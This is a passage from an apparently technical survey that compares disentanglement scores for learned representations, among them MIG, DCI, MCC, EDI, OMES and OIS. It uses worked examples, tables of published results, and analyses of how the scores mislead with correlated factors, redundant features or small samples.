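$$C_k = 1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{ik}\log_N R_{ik},\qquad C=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_k .$$

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) computes informativeness as 1 minus the average prediction error. The 2018 version of the score reported the error itself, so lower values were better.

The copying encoder has a disentanglement of 1, because no feature matters for more than one factor. Its completeness depends on the predictor. If the predictor divides the importance for v₁ equally between the two copies, the column for v₁ is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and its completeness is 1 − log₃2, or about 0.37. If the predictor uses only one copy, the completeness for v₁ is 1. The completeness for v₂ is 1 in both cases, so the average over the two factors is about 0.68 in the first case and 1 in the second.

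In the merging encoder, the first feature has shares (0.5, 0.5, 0) and also scores 0.37. Its weight is 2/3 because the predictor uses it for two of the three factors. The encoder's disentanglement is therefore (2/3) × 0.37 + (1/3) × 1 = 0.58, and its completeness is 1.

### Holding one factor fixed

The *BetaVAE score*, which Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE, does not build a table. It requires sets of images that share the value of one factor while the others vary, which usually means having the program that draws the images. In Locatello and colleagues' implementation, the steps are:

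1. Pick a factor and a value for it, and draw two batches of 64 images that all have that value.
2. Pair the images across the two batches, and take the absolute difference of each feature within every pair.
3. Average the differences over the 64 pairs. This gives one number per feature.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and train a linear classifier to predict from these numbers which factor was the same in both batches.

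The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new examples. The reasoning is that a feature that follows the factor a pair shares will hardly differ within that pair. A score of 1 means that the classifier always identifies the shared factor, which can happen even when the features are not disentangled. Suppose three features encode v₁ + v₂, v₂ + v₃ and v₃ + v₁. Fixing v₁ makes the first and third features vary less, fixing v₂ does the same to the first and second, and fixing v₃ to the second and third. Because these patterns differ, a linear classifier can tell the factors apart even though every feature mixes two of them.

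Kim and Mnih designed the *FactorVAE score* in 2018 to address this. One draws a batch of 64 images that share the value of one factor, computes each feature's variance within the batch, and divides it by that feature's variance over the whole dataset. The classifier receives only the index of the feature with the smallest result, and predicts the factor that was most often shared when that index occurred in training. In the example with three sums, two features tie for the smallest result each time. Each feature is therefore selected equally often for two factors, and the accuracy falls to about 50%.

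Neither score drops when an encoder duplicates a feature. In the copying encoder, fixing v₁ holds both copies constant, and each copy identifies the right factor. Both scores are also above zero at chance level, since a classifier that guesses among K factors is right 1/K of the time.

### The mean correlation coefficient

*MCC*, the mean correlation coefficient, is common in theoretical work on whether a method can recover the true factors. It needs the factor values but no trained predictor. One fills the table with correlations, ignores their signs and assigns a different feature to each factor so that the average correlation is as high as possible:

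$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\mathrm{corr}(z_{\pi(k)},v_k)\right| ,$$

where π(k) is the feature assigned to factor k. A score of 1 means that every factor has its own perfectly correlated feature. The score does not depend on any features left over, so the copying encoder gets 1.

MCC can be moderately high even when the features mix the factors completely. For two independent factors v₁ and v₂, the features (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2 score 0 on MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement. But each feature has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71.

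The table lists the scores of the two example encoders. SAP uses R². The merging encoder's MCC counts the factor without its own feature as 0.

| Score | Copying encoder | Merging encoder | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.50 | 1 | One feature determines each factor, and the others tell nothing about it |
| SAP | 0.50 | 0.67 | One feature predicts each factor linearly without error, and the others do not predict it at all |
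| Modularity score | 1 | 0.75 | Each feature carries information about one factor only |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.58 | The predictor uses each feature for one factor only |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 or 1 | 1 | The predictor uses one feature for each factor |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 | The predictor recovers every factor without error |
| BetaVAE score | 1 | About 1 | A linear classifier always identifies the fixed factor |
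| FactorVAE score | 1 | 0.67 | The least variable feature always identifies the fixed factor |
| MCC | 1 | 0.63 | Each factor has its own perfectly correlated feature |

All these calculations assume independent factors. If the factors are correlated, even perfect features can lose points.

### Agreement across 14,000 trained models

Such clear-cut encoders are rare in practice, so the scores might still rank trained models in the same order. Locatello and colleagues tested this in 2020 with more than 14,000 models. They trained six kinds of VAE on eight datasets, with six strengths of the training penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. Four of the datasets were dSprites and three variants with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. They computed rank correlations between seven scores: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP, modularity, DCI disentanglement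 and the *interventional robustness score* (IRS), which measures how far features move when other factors change.

On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* variants, all the scores were strongly correlated with each other except modularity and, to some extent, IRS. On the other datasets, the correlations were mild. BetaVAE agreed especially well with FactorVAE, as did MIG with DCI disentanglement.

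The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, since MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. Locatello and colleagues found part of the explanation by applying different formulas to the same table. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness then agreed closely with one another and less with DCI disentanglement. SAP had looked less like MIG only because its table came from linear classifiers rather than mutual information. Another part of the explanation is that the trained VAEs tended either to match features and factors one to one or to mix many with many, and in both cases modularity and compactness rise and fall together. The correlation therefore reflects the VAEs as much as the scores, and might not hold for a method that duplicates features.

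Individual models could still get very different results from different scores. Locatello and colleagues show two models of three-dimensional scenes that look about equally disentangled when one varies their features. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but DCI disentanglement reverses the order, at 0.77 and 0.94.

In another experiment, they selected the training settings that did best on one randomly chosen score, then compared a model trained with those settings but a different seed to a randomly selected model. On the dataset and score used for selection, the model with the chosen settings did at least as well as the random one in 81.9% of trials. On the same dataset but a different score, this fell to 62.1%, so one score is only a modest guide to choosing a model that does well on another.

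### Tests with constructed features

Nobody knows how disentangled a trained model really is, so researchers cannot use trained models to check which score is right. In most of their experiments, Carbonneau and colleagues therefore computed features from the factors with a formula instead of training a model. This let them change one property at a time.

The noise experiment began with eight features identical to eight factors and gradually replaced the features with random numbers. Explicitness should fall as noise increases, while modularity and compactness should ideally stay high until little signal is left. Most scores started at 1 and ended near 0, as they should. But DCI disentanglement and completeness stayed above 0.3 on pure noise when the predictor was a lasso. The lasso penalty sets many weights to zero, and the few that stay nonzero by chance look like one-to-one relations. MIG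 and the other information-based scores fell quickly even at moderate noise, because small disturbances push values into neighbouring bins.

**Mixing.** Next, they blended each feature with its neighbour until every feature depended equally on two factors and every factor affected two features. The BetaVAE score stayed at 1 throughout, for the same reason as in the example with three sums. Several gap-based scores dropped to 0, so they could not distinguish a feature that mixes two factors from one that mixes all eight. DCI can, because its entropy reaches the maximum only when all factors matter equally. For an equal mixture of two factors out of eight, D is 1 − log₈2, or 0.67.

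**Duplicates.** They also gave each factor several features, which leaves modularity perfect but reduces compactness. All the encoders in the table have eight features.

| Encoding of each factor | MIG | SAP | DCI completeness, random forest | DCI completeness, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine of an angle | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Two copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Four copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

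MIG and SAP give two copies and four copies the same score because both compare only the top two features. The random forest spreads its importance over the copies, while lasso puts all the weight on one copy, so the completeness score computed from lasso misses the duplication. The copying encoder has the same ambiguity, with a completeness of 0.37 or 1 for the copied factor. Two copies lower completeness less here only because the logarithm's base is the number of features, which is eight instead of three.

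**Curved relations.** Many scores fell as the S-shaped curve relating each feature to its factor became steeper, even though the encoder remained perfect. Linear predictors fit the curve badly, and bins of equal width also fail because most values fall in the middle bins.

**Unmeasured factors.** They also calculated the scores without some of the eight factors, leaving the encoder unchanged. Most scores stayed at their maximum, but the modularity score and IRS fell.

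Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with a random forest is the best all-round choice. But it was by far the slowest score they tested, and it needs careful tuning because an overfitted forest exaggerates explicitness and understates the other two properties. They advise against relying on the intervention-based scores, which include BetaVAE and FactorVAE. They also recommend reporting each property and each factor separately, because one average cannot show whether an encoder is mediocre on every factor or fails on just one.

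Some researchers consider modularity more important than compactness in practice. Some useful factors, such as a speaker's identity or the lighting in a picture, have too many aspects for a single number to capture, so an encoder should spread them over several features. A low MIG may therefore reflect a sensible encoding.

Several later scores try to repair MIG's blind spot for merged factors. *MIG-sup* calculates the gap from the feature's side, between the two factors it tells most about, and researchers report it next to MIG. *JEMMIG* puts both properties into one number by adding the joint entropy of a factor and its best feature:

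$$\mathrm{JEMMIG}_k = H(v_k,z_a)-I(z_a;v_k)+I(z_b;v_k).$$

Lower values are better. In the merging encoder, the score is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit for v₁, because the feature carries an extra bit about v₂, and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits for v₃, which has a feature to itself.

### DCI-ES: how easily a predictor can use the features

Informativeness alone is easy to achieve. Raw pixels contain all the information about an image's factors, so a powerful enough predictor can recover the factors from them. Eastwood and colleagues therefore added a measure of how powerful the predictor has to be, which they call *explicitness* (E). Carbonneau and colleagues use the same word more broadly, for the property called informativeness in DCI.

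To compute E, one trains a series of predictors of increasing capacity, such as random forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plots their error against capacity. The score compares the area between this curve and its lowest point with the area of a reference triangle:

$$E = 1-\frac{\text{area above the lowest error}}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^{b}-\ell^{*})} .$$

Here κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓᵇ is the error of a baseline such as always predicting the average, and ℓ* is the lowest possible error. Suppose predictors with capacities 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the baseline error is 1. The area is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the triangle's area is 1, so E is 0.5. If the simplest predictor reaches the lowest error, E is 1.

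The final score, *size* (S), is the number of factors divided by the number of features. It matters because encoders with more features tend to do better on the other measures. For autoencoders trained on real photographs of a robot arm, which have seven factors, informativeness rose from 0.75 with five features to 0.99 with ten. Explicitness rose from 0.72 with ten features to 0.93 with 500.

Eastwood and colleagues also connect DCI to *identifiability*, the question of whether features must match the true factors apart from harmless changes. Suppose there are as many features as factors and D = C = 1. Each factor then depends on one feature, and no feature serves two factors, so the importance table pairs them off one to one. If informativeness is also 1, the predictor recovers each factor exactly from its own feature. What remains uncertain depends on which scores are perfect:

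- If D, C and I are all 1, each feature is an invertible function of a single factor. The order of the features is arbitrary.
- If E is also 1 and the simplest predictor is linear, each feature equals its factor, apart from a possible change of sign, once both have the same scale.
- If only I and E are 1, the features may be any invertible linear mixture of the factors.

One needs D and C as well because, in the last case, a linear predictor recovers every factor perfectly from an evenly mixed encoder even though D is 0.

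This result requires an importance of zero to mean that the predictor does not use the feature at all. Measures based on average performance can violate this condition, because a feature that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts may have an average importance of zero. SAGE, the method Eastwood and colleagues use to extend DCI to neural-network predictors, may have this problem. Random forests meet the condition, but they are not invertible, so the proof does not apply to them. The result also covers only perfect scores, so it does not show how close an encoder's features must be to the true factors when D is 0.9.

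### EDI and OMES

Two scores from 2024 address weaknesses that the controlled tests exposed. Julka and colleagues' *EDI*, the exclusivity disentanglement index, keeps DCI's three-part structure but replaces the predictor with mutual information. Each entry of its table is the share of the available information that one feature supplies:

$$R_{ik}=\frac{I(z_i;v_k)}{I(z_1,\dots,z_N;v_k)} .$$

One set of scores uses a small neural network instead of bins to estimate mutual information. The *exclusivity* of a row (a feature) or column (a factor) is its largest entry minus the root mean square of the others. Compactness is the average exclusivity of the columns. Modularity is calculated by adding up the exclusivity of the features that mainly follow each factor, capping each total at 1 and averaging the totals over the factors. Explicitness is the information that all features together supply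 about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy.

For the copying encoder, EDI modularity is 1. The column for v₁ is (1, 0, 1), so its compactness is 1 − √(1/2), or 0.29. The average compactness over both factors is 0.65.

Julka and colleagues tested EDI and older scores on eight constructed encoders, one for each combination of high and low modularity, compactness and explicitness. When two factors shared a feature but the encoder was otherwise perfect, the FactorVAE score was 0.67, the modularity score 0.75, DCI disentanglement 0.57 and EDI modularity 0.43. The formulas give nearly the same values for the merging encoder. Julka and colleagues think EDI's lower value better reflects the low modularity. But all four scores detect the fault, and there is no independent standard for deciding whether 0.43 or 0.57 is the right value.

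EDI has a clearer advantage when relations are nonlinear: its score stayed at 1 while DCI's fell. However, that comparison computed DCI with a lasso, and Carbonneau and colleagues had already found that a random forest handles such relations better. Such predictors take much longer to train, so part of EDI's advantage is speed.

On 45 models trained on three-dimensional scenes, EDI agreed with most of the other scores, but DCI agreed with few of them. MIG was negatively correlated with every other score except EDI's compactness. In Locatello and colleagues' study, by contrast, MIG and DCI matched closely. Julka and colleagues suggest that their DCI predictor may have needed more tuning.

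Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, proposed *OMES*, which needs pairs of images that differ in only one factor. This is the opposite of BetaVAE and FactorVAE, whose images have only one factor in common, and such pairs are often easier to collect, for example from video. For each factor, one takes the pairs in which it changes and correlates each feature's values in the first images with its values in the second. A feature that ignores the factor has the same value in both images, so the correlation is 1. The association between feature h and factor j is

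$$S_{hj}=1-|\mathrm{corr}| .$$

OMES then compares the table with an ideal one that has a single 1 in each relevant row or column and 0 everywhere else. The *overlap score* (OS) does this for rows and measures modularity. The *multiple encoding score* (MES) does it for columns and measures compactness. Each is 1 minus the average absolute difference from the ideal, and one can use the best match among the features or the average over them. The total is

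$$\mathrm{OMES}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{OS}_j+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MES}_j\big],$$

where α sets the balance between the two properties.

Suppose the changed factor's value in the second image is drawn at random and may equal the old one. With the best match and α = 0.5, the copying encoder scores 0.92 and the merging encoder 0.81, so OMES penalizes both faults only mildly. Averaging over many entries can also give very different factors the same score. In an encoder with ten features, a factor with two perfect copies has an MES of 0.9, and so does a factor that no feature follows.

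Using the absolute correlation also lowers scores for factors with few values. If the two images in a pair never share the factor's value and there are n equally likely values, even a perfect feature has a correlation of −1/(n − 1) across pairs. With 32 positions, the association is 0.97. With the three shapes in dSprites it is only 0.5, and with a binary factor it is 0. Dapueto and colleagues attribute their low scores for shape to blurry reconstructions, but this limit could also contribute.

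Across 5,400 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released, OMES correlated strongly with MIG and DCI and only mildly with BetaVAE, FactorVAE and modularity.

### Which scores researchers use now

Researchers still use the older scores alongside the newer ones. In 2024, Dapueto and colleagues described DCI and MIG as the most widely used scores, and both still appear in papers from 2026. *DECAFS* (Jain, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an image generator on dSprites with four scores from 2018 or earlier. The table compares the generator with two competing methods.

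| Model | DCI | MIG | SAP | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues' model | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| InfoGAN | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| FactorVAE | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The new model is perfect on two scores and last on another. This may be because SAP relies on linear prediction and raw accuracy, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm it. The other models' results come from earlier papers, and DCI in particular can change with the choice and tuning of the predictor. Each model also has only one result per score. In Locatello and colleagues' study, the training method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from the random seed.

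In 2026, Lang and colleagues checked their label-free index against the BetaVAE score, even though Carbonneau and colleagues had documented that score's failures. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* reports MIG separately for each factor. In its comparison of two VAEs, the model with the higher MIG on most factors had the lower MIG on one factor, which a single average would have hidden.

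## Errors in factor-based scores: correlated factors, extra features and small samples

The worked examples for the factor-based scores assumed independent factors, similar numbers of features and factors, and enough data to ignore chance. Joshi and colleagues tested what happens to the scores when these conditions fail. They drew factor values from a chosen distribution and computed the features with a formula instead of training an encoder. They therefore knew exactly how features and factors were related, and could attribute any wrong score to the scoring method. Carbonneau and colleagues had also used constructed features, but mostly to vary the encoder. Joshi and colleagues varied the data too, using factors that were independent, correlated or linked by an exact equation. They acknowledge that this design cannot show how often the same errors occur with trained encoders.

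Most of the tests used 5 or 10 factors and 1,000 samples. They focused on MCC, DCI disentanglement and R², the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the features explains. MCC is the most widely used of the three. In the same study's review of 62 conference papers on recovering factors, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

R² performed well in several of the tests. However, like DCI informativeness, it shows only that the features contain the factors, not that each feature follows a single factor.

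### Correlated factors

Suppose two factors, v₁ and v₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A feature that mixes them equally is

$$z=\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} .$$

The variance of v₁ + v₂ is 1 + 1 + 2ρ, so dividing by √(2 + 2ρ) gives z a variance of 1. The covariance of v₁ with v₁ + v₂ is 1 + ρ. The correlation between the feature and the factor is therefore

$$\mathrm{corr}(z,v_1)=\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}} .$$

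The correlation between z and v₁ is 0.71 when the factors are independent, 0.87 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.97 when ρ = 0.9. By symmetry, the correlation with v₂ is the same. An encoder whose two features both equal z therefore has an MCC of 0.97 at ρ = 0.9, even though its output for an input with a high v₁ and a low v₂ is the same as for one with the values swapped.

Correlation has a similar effect when the mixing is weaker. For the features v₁ + 0.5v₂ and 0.5v₁ + v₂, MCC is 0.89 with independent factors and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. It falls to a minimum of 0.87 at ρ = −0.5 and approaches 1 as ρ approaches −1. In the experiments, the MCC of mixed encoders also rose towards that of perfect ones as the correlation increased, and the bias was stronger with more factors.

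The score accurately reflects the feature's correlation of 0.97 with each factor in these data. But researchers report MCC as evidence that each factor has its own feature, and a high value does not support that claim when the factors are correlated. Separate features can be distinguished from a shared one only on inputs where the two factors differ.

MIG has the opposite problem and scores perfect encoders too low when factors are correlated. For a perfect encoder of at least five factors, it fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. To see why, suppose two binary factors, v₁ and v₂, are each 0 or 1 equally often, agree in 90% of images, and each have a perfect feature. The feature for v₁ gives 1 bit of information about v₁, and the feature for v₂ gives 0.53 bits about v₁ because the factors are correlated. The gap is 0.47 bits, so MIG is 0.47 even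 though both features are perfect.

DCI disentanglement depended less on the correlation, but it was close to zero for almost any linear mixing. A low score is correct for a measure of whether each feature follows one factor, but Joshi and colleagues count it as an error because the mixed features still contain all the information. The practical drawback is that the score hardly distinguishes a mixed encoder from one that has learned nothing.

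DCI disentanglement can also drop for a perfect encoder if one factor determines another. For example, when v₂ = v₁³, the feature for either factor predicts the other factor exactly. A flexible predictor, such as a set of decision trees, may use either feature for either factor, which spreads the importance over both features. The drop was largest with few factors, and more data did not remove it.

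### Lost and redundant factors

In another test, the encoder had a perfect feature for some of ten independent factors and none for the rest. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, as it should, but MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor had a feature, because Joshi and colleagues' version averages only over the matched pairs. Counting each unmatched factor as zero would give 0.1 in that case. Papers that report MCC for encoders with fewer features than factors therefore need to state which version they use.

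Joshi and colleagues report conflicting results for DCI disentanglement. They prove that it approaches 1 however many factors are lost, because a factor that no feature predicts has zero importances and drops out of the weighted average. Their summary also reports a perfect score with nine of ten factors missing, but their experiment shows a steady decline. The scaling of the importances may explain the difference. The proof uses raw importances, whereas scaling each factor's importances to add up to 1, as in the version described earlier, gives full weight to even tiny chance importances for a lost factor. With one feature and ten factors, the feature would then have an importance of 1 for every factor, and its disentanglement would be 0.

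An encoder can lose a factor without losing information. If v₂ = v₁³, an encoder without a feature for v₂ can still recover it from v₁. R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 when only this redundant factor was missing. But when the missing factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, all the scores fell just as they did when the encoder lost an independent factor. A low score can therefore result from redundant entries in the list of factors, even when the encoder has kept all the information.

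### More features than factors

Sparse autoencoders have far more features than there are labelled factors, so it matters whether extra features change a score. With 20 factors and 40 features, MCC and DCI disentanglement still gave mixed encoders lower scores than disentangled ones. Problems appeared as the number of features per factor grew. In tests with five factors, the DCI disentanglement of a linearly mixed encoder rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the features were designed to be no less mixed.

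Chance probably contributes to this rise. If each feature points in a random direction in the space of five independent factors, the best of five features typically has a correlation of about 0.69 with a given factor, and the best of 50 typically reaches 0.90. If the predictor relies on the few features that happen to align well with a factor, DCI's weighting makes the score reflect those features instead of the whole encoder.

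MCC can have the reverse error when an encoder spreads each factor over several features. Joshi and colleagues encoded a factor as a sine and a cosine, or divided its range into intervals and gave each interval a feature that was active only when the factor's value lay in it. Each feature depended on only one factor, but none captured all of it. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

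With ten features per factor, the mixed encoder's DCI score of 0.80 is too high and the disentangled encoder's MCC of 0.65 is too low. R² also collapsed for an encoder that kept one good feature per factor but added nonlinear mixtures of several factors. The only extra features that left all three scores unchanged were plain rescaled copies. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and comparing them with the scores of an encoder that has as many features as factors.

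### Scores from pure noise

An encoder that outputs random numbers should score zero. MCC does not, because it selects the best match from many candidates. In a sample of n inputs, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly zero. Its typical size is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. With m random features, the largest of the m chance correlations with a given factor is roughly

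$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} .$$

If there are many more features than factors, nearly every factor can have its own best match, so MCC is also close to this value. The table gives the result for several sizes.

| Random features (m) | 100 samples | 400 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 65,536 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

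MCC in the experiment was much higher than the formula predicts. With as many features as factors, MCC was about 0.3 at a feature-to-sample ratio of 0.1, 0.83 at a ratio of 0.5, and 0.95 at a ratio of 1. For ten features, the formula gives 0.21, 0.48 and 0.68. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that break down in small samples, but this does not seem to explain all of it. With ten features and 20 samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.4. One would expect a score near 0.8 from about four samples. This would fit if they computed MCC only on the test split, a fifth of the data, although they mention that split only for scores that need a trained predictor.

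The discrepancy matters because they conclude that the ratio of features to samples governs the error, and consider MCC unreliable when the ratio exceeds 0.1. One of their examples is a Llama language model with 4,096 features and a few hundred labelled inputs, where the ratio can reach 10. By the formula, random features would score about 0.20 in that case, not 0.95 or more. The score depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of features. Having a thousand times as many features less than doubles the score, while having a tenth as many samples roughly triples it. Still, if random features score 0.20, an MCC of 0.30 is weak evidence that a language model's features match the labelled factors.

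The formula is also too optimistic for sparse features. Suppose a factor is present in 2 of 400 texts, and a feature is active in only one text. If that text is one of the two, the correlation is 0.71. The chance of this is 1 in 200 if the feature's text is random, so among thousands of such features a few will almost certainly reach that correlation. Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors like this one, although labels for text are often discrete.

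One recommendation is to compute every score on a random encoder as well, using the same numbers of features, factors and samples, and to report the result next to the real score. This takes little computation, but the random features should resemble the real ones. One way to ensure this is to shuffle the real feature values among the inputs, which preserves how often each feature is active but breaks its link to the factors.

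The other scores were less affected by noise. R² stayed near zero because Joshi and colleagues computed it on inputs that were not used to fit the regression. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce, probably because the predictor picked up a few features by chance. However, both scores needed about 500 samples to become stable, whereas MCC needed about 100. With 50 samples and curved relations between features and factors, R² had a standard deviation of about 0.35 between runs, compared with less than 0.01 for the correlation-based scores. A score can therefore vary less between runs than the others and still be inflated more by noise.

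### Adjusting scores for correlated factors

Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, correct MIG by changing what they divide by. Let z₁ be the feature meant to encode v₁, and suppose the next most informative feature about v₁ is z₂, which is meant to encode v₂. Their dependency-aware score is

$$\mathrm{DMIG}(v_1)=\frac{I(z_1;v_1)-I(z_2;v_1)}{H(v_1\mid v_2)} .$$

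The divisor is the uncertainty about v₁ that remains once v₂ is known, which is the largest gap perfect features can achieve. In the example of two binary factors that agree 90% of the time, the gap and the divisor are both 0.47 bits, so the score is 1. If the next most informative feature is not assigned to any factor, the divisor is H(v₁), as in ordinary MIG.

DMIG was tested on NSynth, a collection of recorded musical notes, using a VAE with 512 features. One feature was trained to follow a note's brightness and another to follow its depth. These qualities are strongly correlated because both depend on how the sound's energy is spread over frequencies. MIG was only about 0.01, even though the rank correlations between the features and the qualities showed that the encoding had succeeded. DMIG rose past 1, and most of the improvement in the rank correlations came before it reached 1.

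The score can exceed 1 because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, so H(v₁ | v₂) is no longer an upper limit on the gap. The correction also magnifies errors when factors nearly determine each other. If two binary factors agree 99% of the time, the divisor is 0.08 bits, and an error of 0.02 bits in the mutual information changes the score by 0.25. The correction makes the number easier to interpret, but MIG and DMIG were almost proportional in the experiment, so it would rarely change which of two encoders scores higher on the same data.

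Another solution is to leave out the most dependent factors. *NashAE* (Yeats, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this in its *total AUROC difference*, or TAD, designed for CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces. Pairs such as *male* and *wearing lipstick* are too dependent to count. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute has a higher feature value than a randomly chosen face without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each remaining attribute, TAD subtracts the second-best feature's AUROC from the best feature's, then adds up the differences. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026), which still uses TAD, states the exclusion rule as a limit on mutual information of 20% of an attribute's entropy.

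Under that limit, two attributes that are each present in half of the images can still agree in 75% of them. If each attribute has a perfect yes-or-no feature, the feature for one predicts the other with an AUROC of 0.75. The difference is then 0.25 for each attribute, compared with the 0.5 that perfect features would get if the attributes were independent.

TAD also covers few attributes in practice. Yeats and colleagues count an attribute as captured if some feature has an AUROC of at least 0.75 for it. The table shows averages over three runs. NashAE, their own method, is an autoencoder trained so that no feature can be predicted from the others, and λ is the weight of that objective.

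| Model | TAD | Attributes captured |
|---|---|---|
| NashAE, λ = 0 (ordinary autoencoder) | 0.24 | 5.3 |
| NashAE, λ = 0.2 | 0.54 | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE, β = 15 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| β-VAE, β = 100 | 0.35 | 2.3 |

The ordinary autoencoder captured the most attributes but scored low, which suggests that several of its features carried the same information. β-VAE's total is lower partly because TAD is a sum and β-VAE captured few attributes. These figures don't cover the excluded attributes, which are the ones a model is most likely to confuse.

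### The oracle impurity score

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) keep the correlated factors and compare the features' performance with what the true labels would achieve. They developed the *oracle impurity score* (OIS) for *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then choose an answer from those predictions alone.

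The score needs two tables. In the table for the model, entry (i, j) is the AUROC with which a small neural network predicts the label of concept j from the model's feature for concept i. The "oracle" table is the same except that the network predicts from the true label of concept i. With k concepts,

$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\pi_{ij}-\pi^{\mathrm{oracle}}_{ij}\right)^2},$$

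where π and π^oracle are the two tables. A score of 0 means that each feature predicts the other concepts exactly as well as its own label does.

If two balanced concepts agree in 75% of images, the oracle table has 1 on the diagonal and 0.75 elsewhere. Pure features give the same table, so they score 0 even though the concepts are correlated. If each feature also contains the other concept, the 0.75s become 1s and the score rises to √(2 × 0.25²), or about 0.35.

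Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this with five correlated binary concepts and two sets of constructed features. In the pure set, each feature was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure set, they divided each interval into 16 parts and used the choice of part to encode the other four concepts, so any one feature revealed all five. The scores below are percentages.

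| Score | Pure features | Impure features |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| SAP | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| MIG | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DCI disentanglement | 100.0 | 99.5 |

They suspect that MIG fails here because it depends on how one estimates mutual information. For example, with the 20 equal bins that Locatello and colleagues use, each of the two intervals fills a single bin, so binning erases the code hidden inside it.

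The score also helped explain the effects of correcting a model's concepts by hand. Two models trained on dSprites had similar accuracy, but one limited its concept values to between 0 and 1, while the other let them take any value. Replacing the values of randomly chosen concepts with the true ones improved the limited model's answers but made the unlimited model's much worse. The unlimited model had the higher OIS, which fits the explanation that changing one of its concepts also changed information about others.

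OIS requires a label for every concept and a known pairing between features and concepts. It also misses impurities that can only be detected from several features together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a *niche impurity score* to detect these, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from all the features that are not strongly correlated with it. This score has proved less reliable than OIS. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a comparison in which it appeared to fall as the leakage of information between concepts rose. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) finds that neither impurity score detects models whose concept predictions depend on the wrong part of the image, because both scores compare predictions with labels and never alter the input.

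Both scores remain in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), but values from different papers may not be comparable. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) computes OIS from the importances that DCI uses instead of from AUROC, and leaves out the square root. Across five kinds of model and three datasets, its OIS ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, while DCI disentanglement ranged from 0.18 to 0.99.

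### Testing on uncorrelated data

The most direct remedy is to evaluate the encoder on data in which the factors are independent. An encoder whose two features both equal v₁ + v₂ has an MCC of 0.97 when the factors have a correlation of 0.9, but 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. Using independent factors also prevents correlation from lowering a perfect encoder's MIG.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept model on altered dSprites images, in which the background colour matched the correct answer 75% of the time. On the original images, which have black backgrounds, the model still predicted the concepts accurately but often gave the wrong answer. Its concept features had apparently encoded the background colour too, and both impurity scores were higher than for a model trained on the original images.

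Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, describe a correlation that ordinary labels would not reveal. In their example, two people walk, but one rarely walks briskly. Because brisk walking resembles running, a model may learn to label this person's fast movements as running, and then fail when the person does walk briskly. Balancing the data by person and activity would not expose this error, because both kinds of walking have the same label. Hu and Chen therefore test models on data where these correlations differ from those in training.

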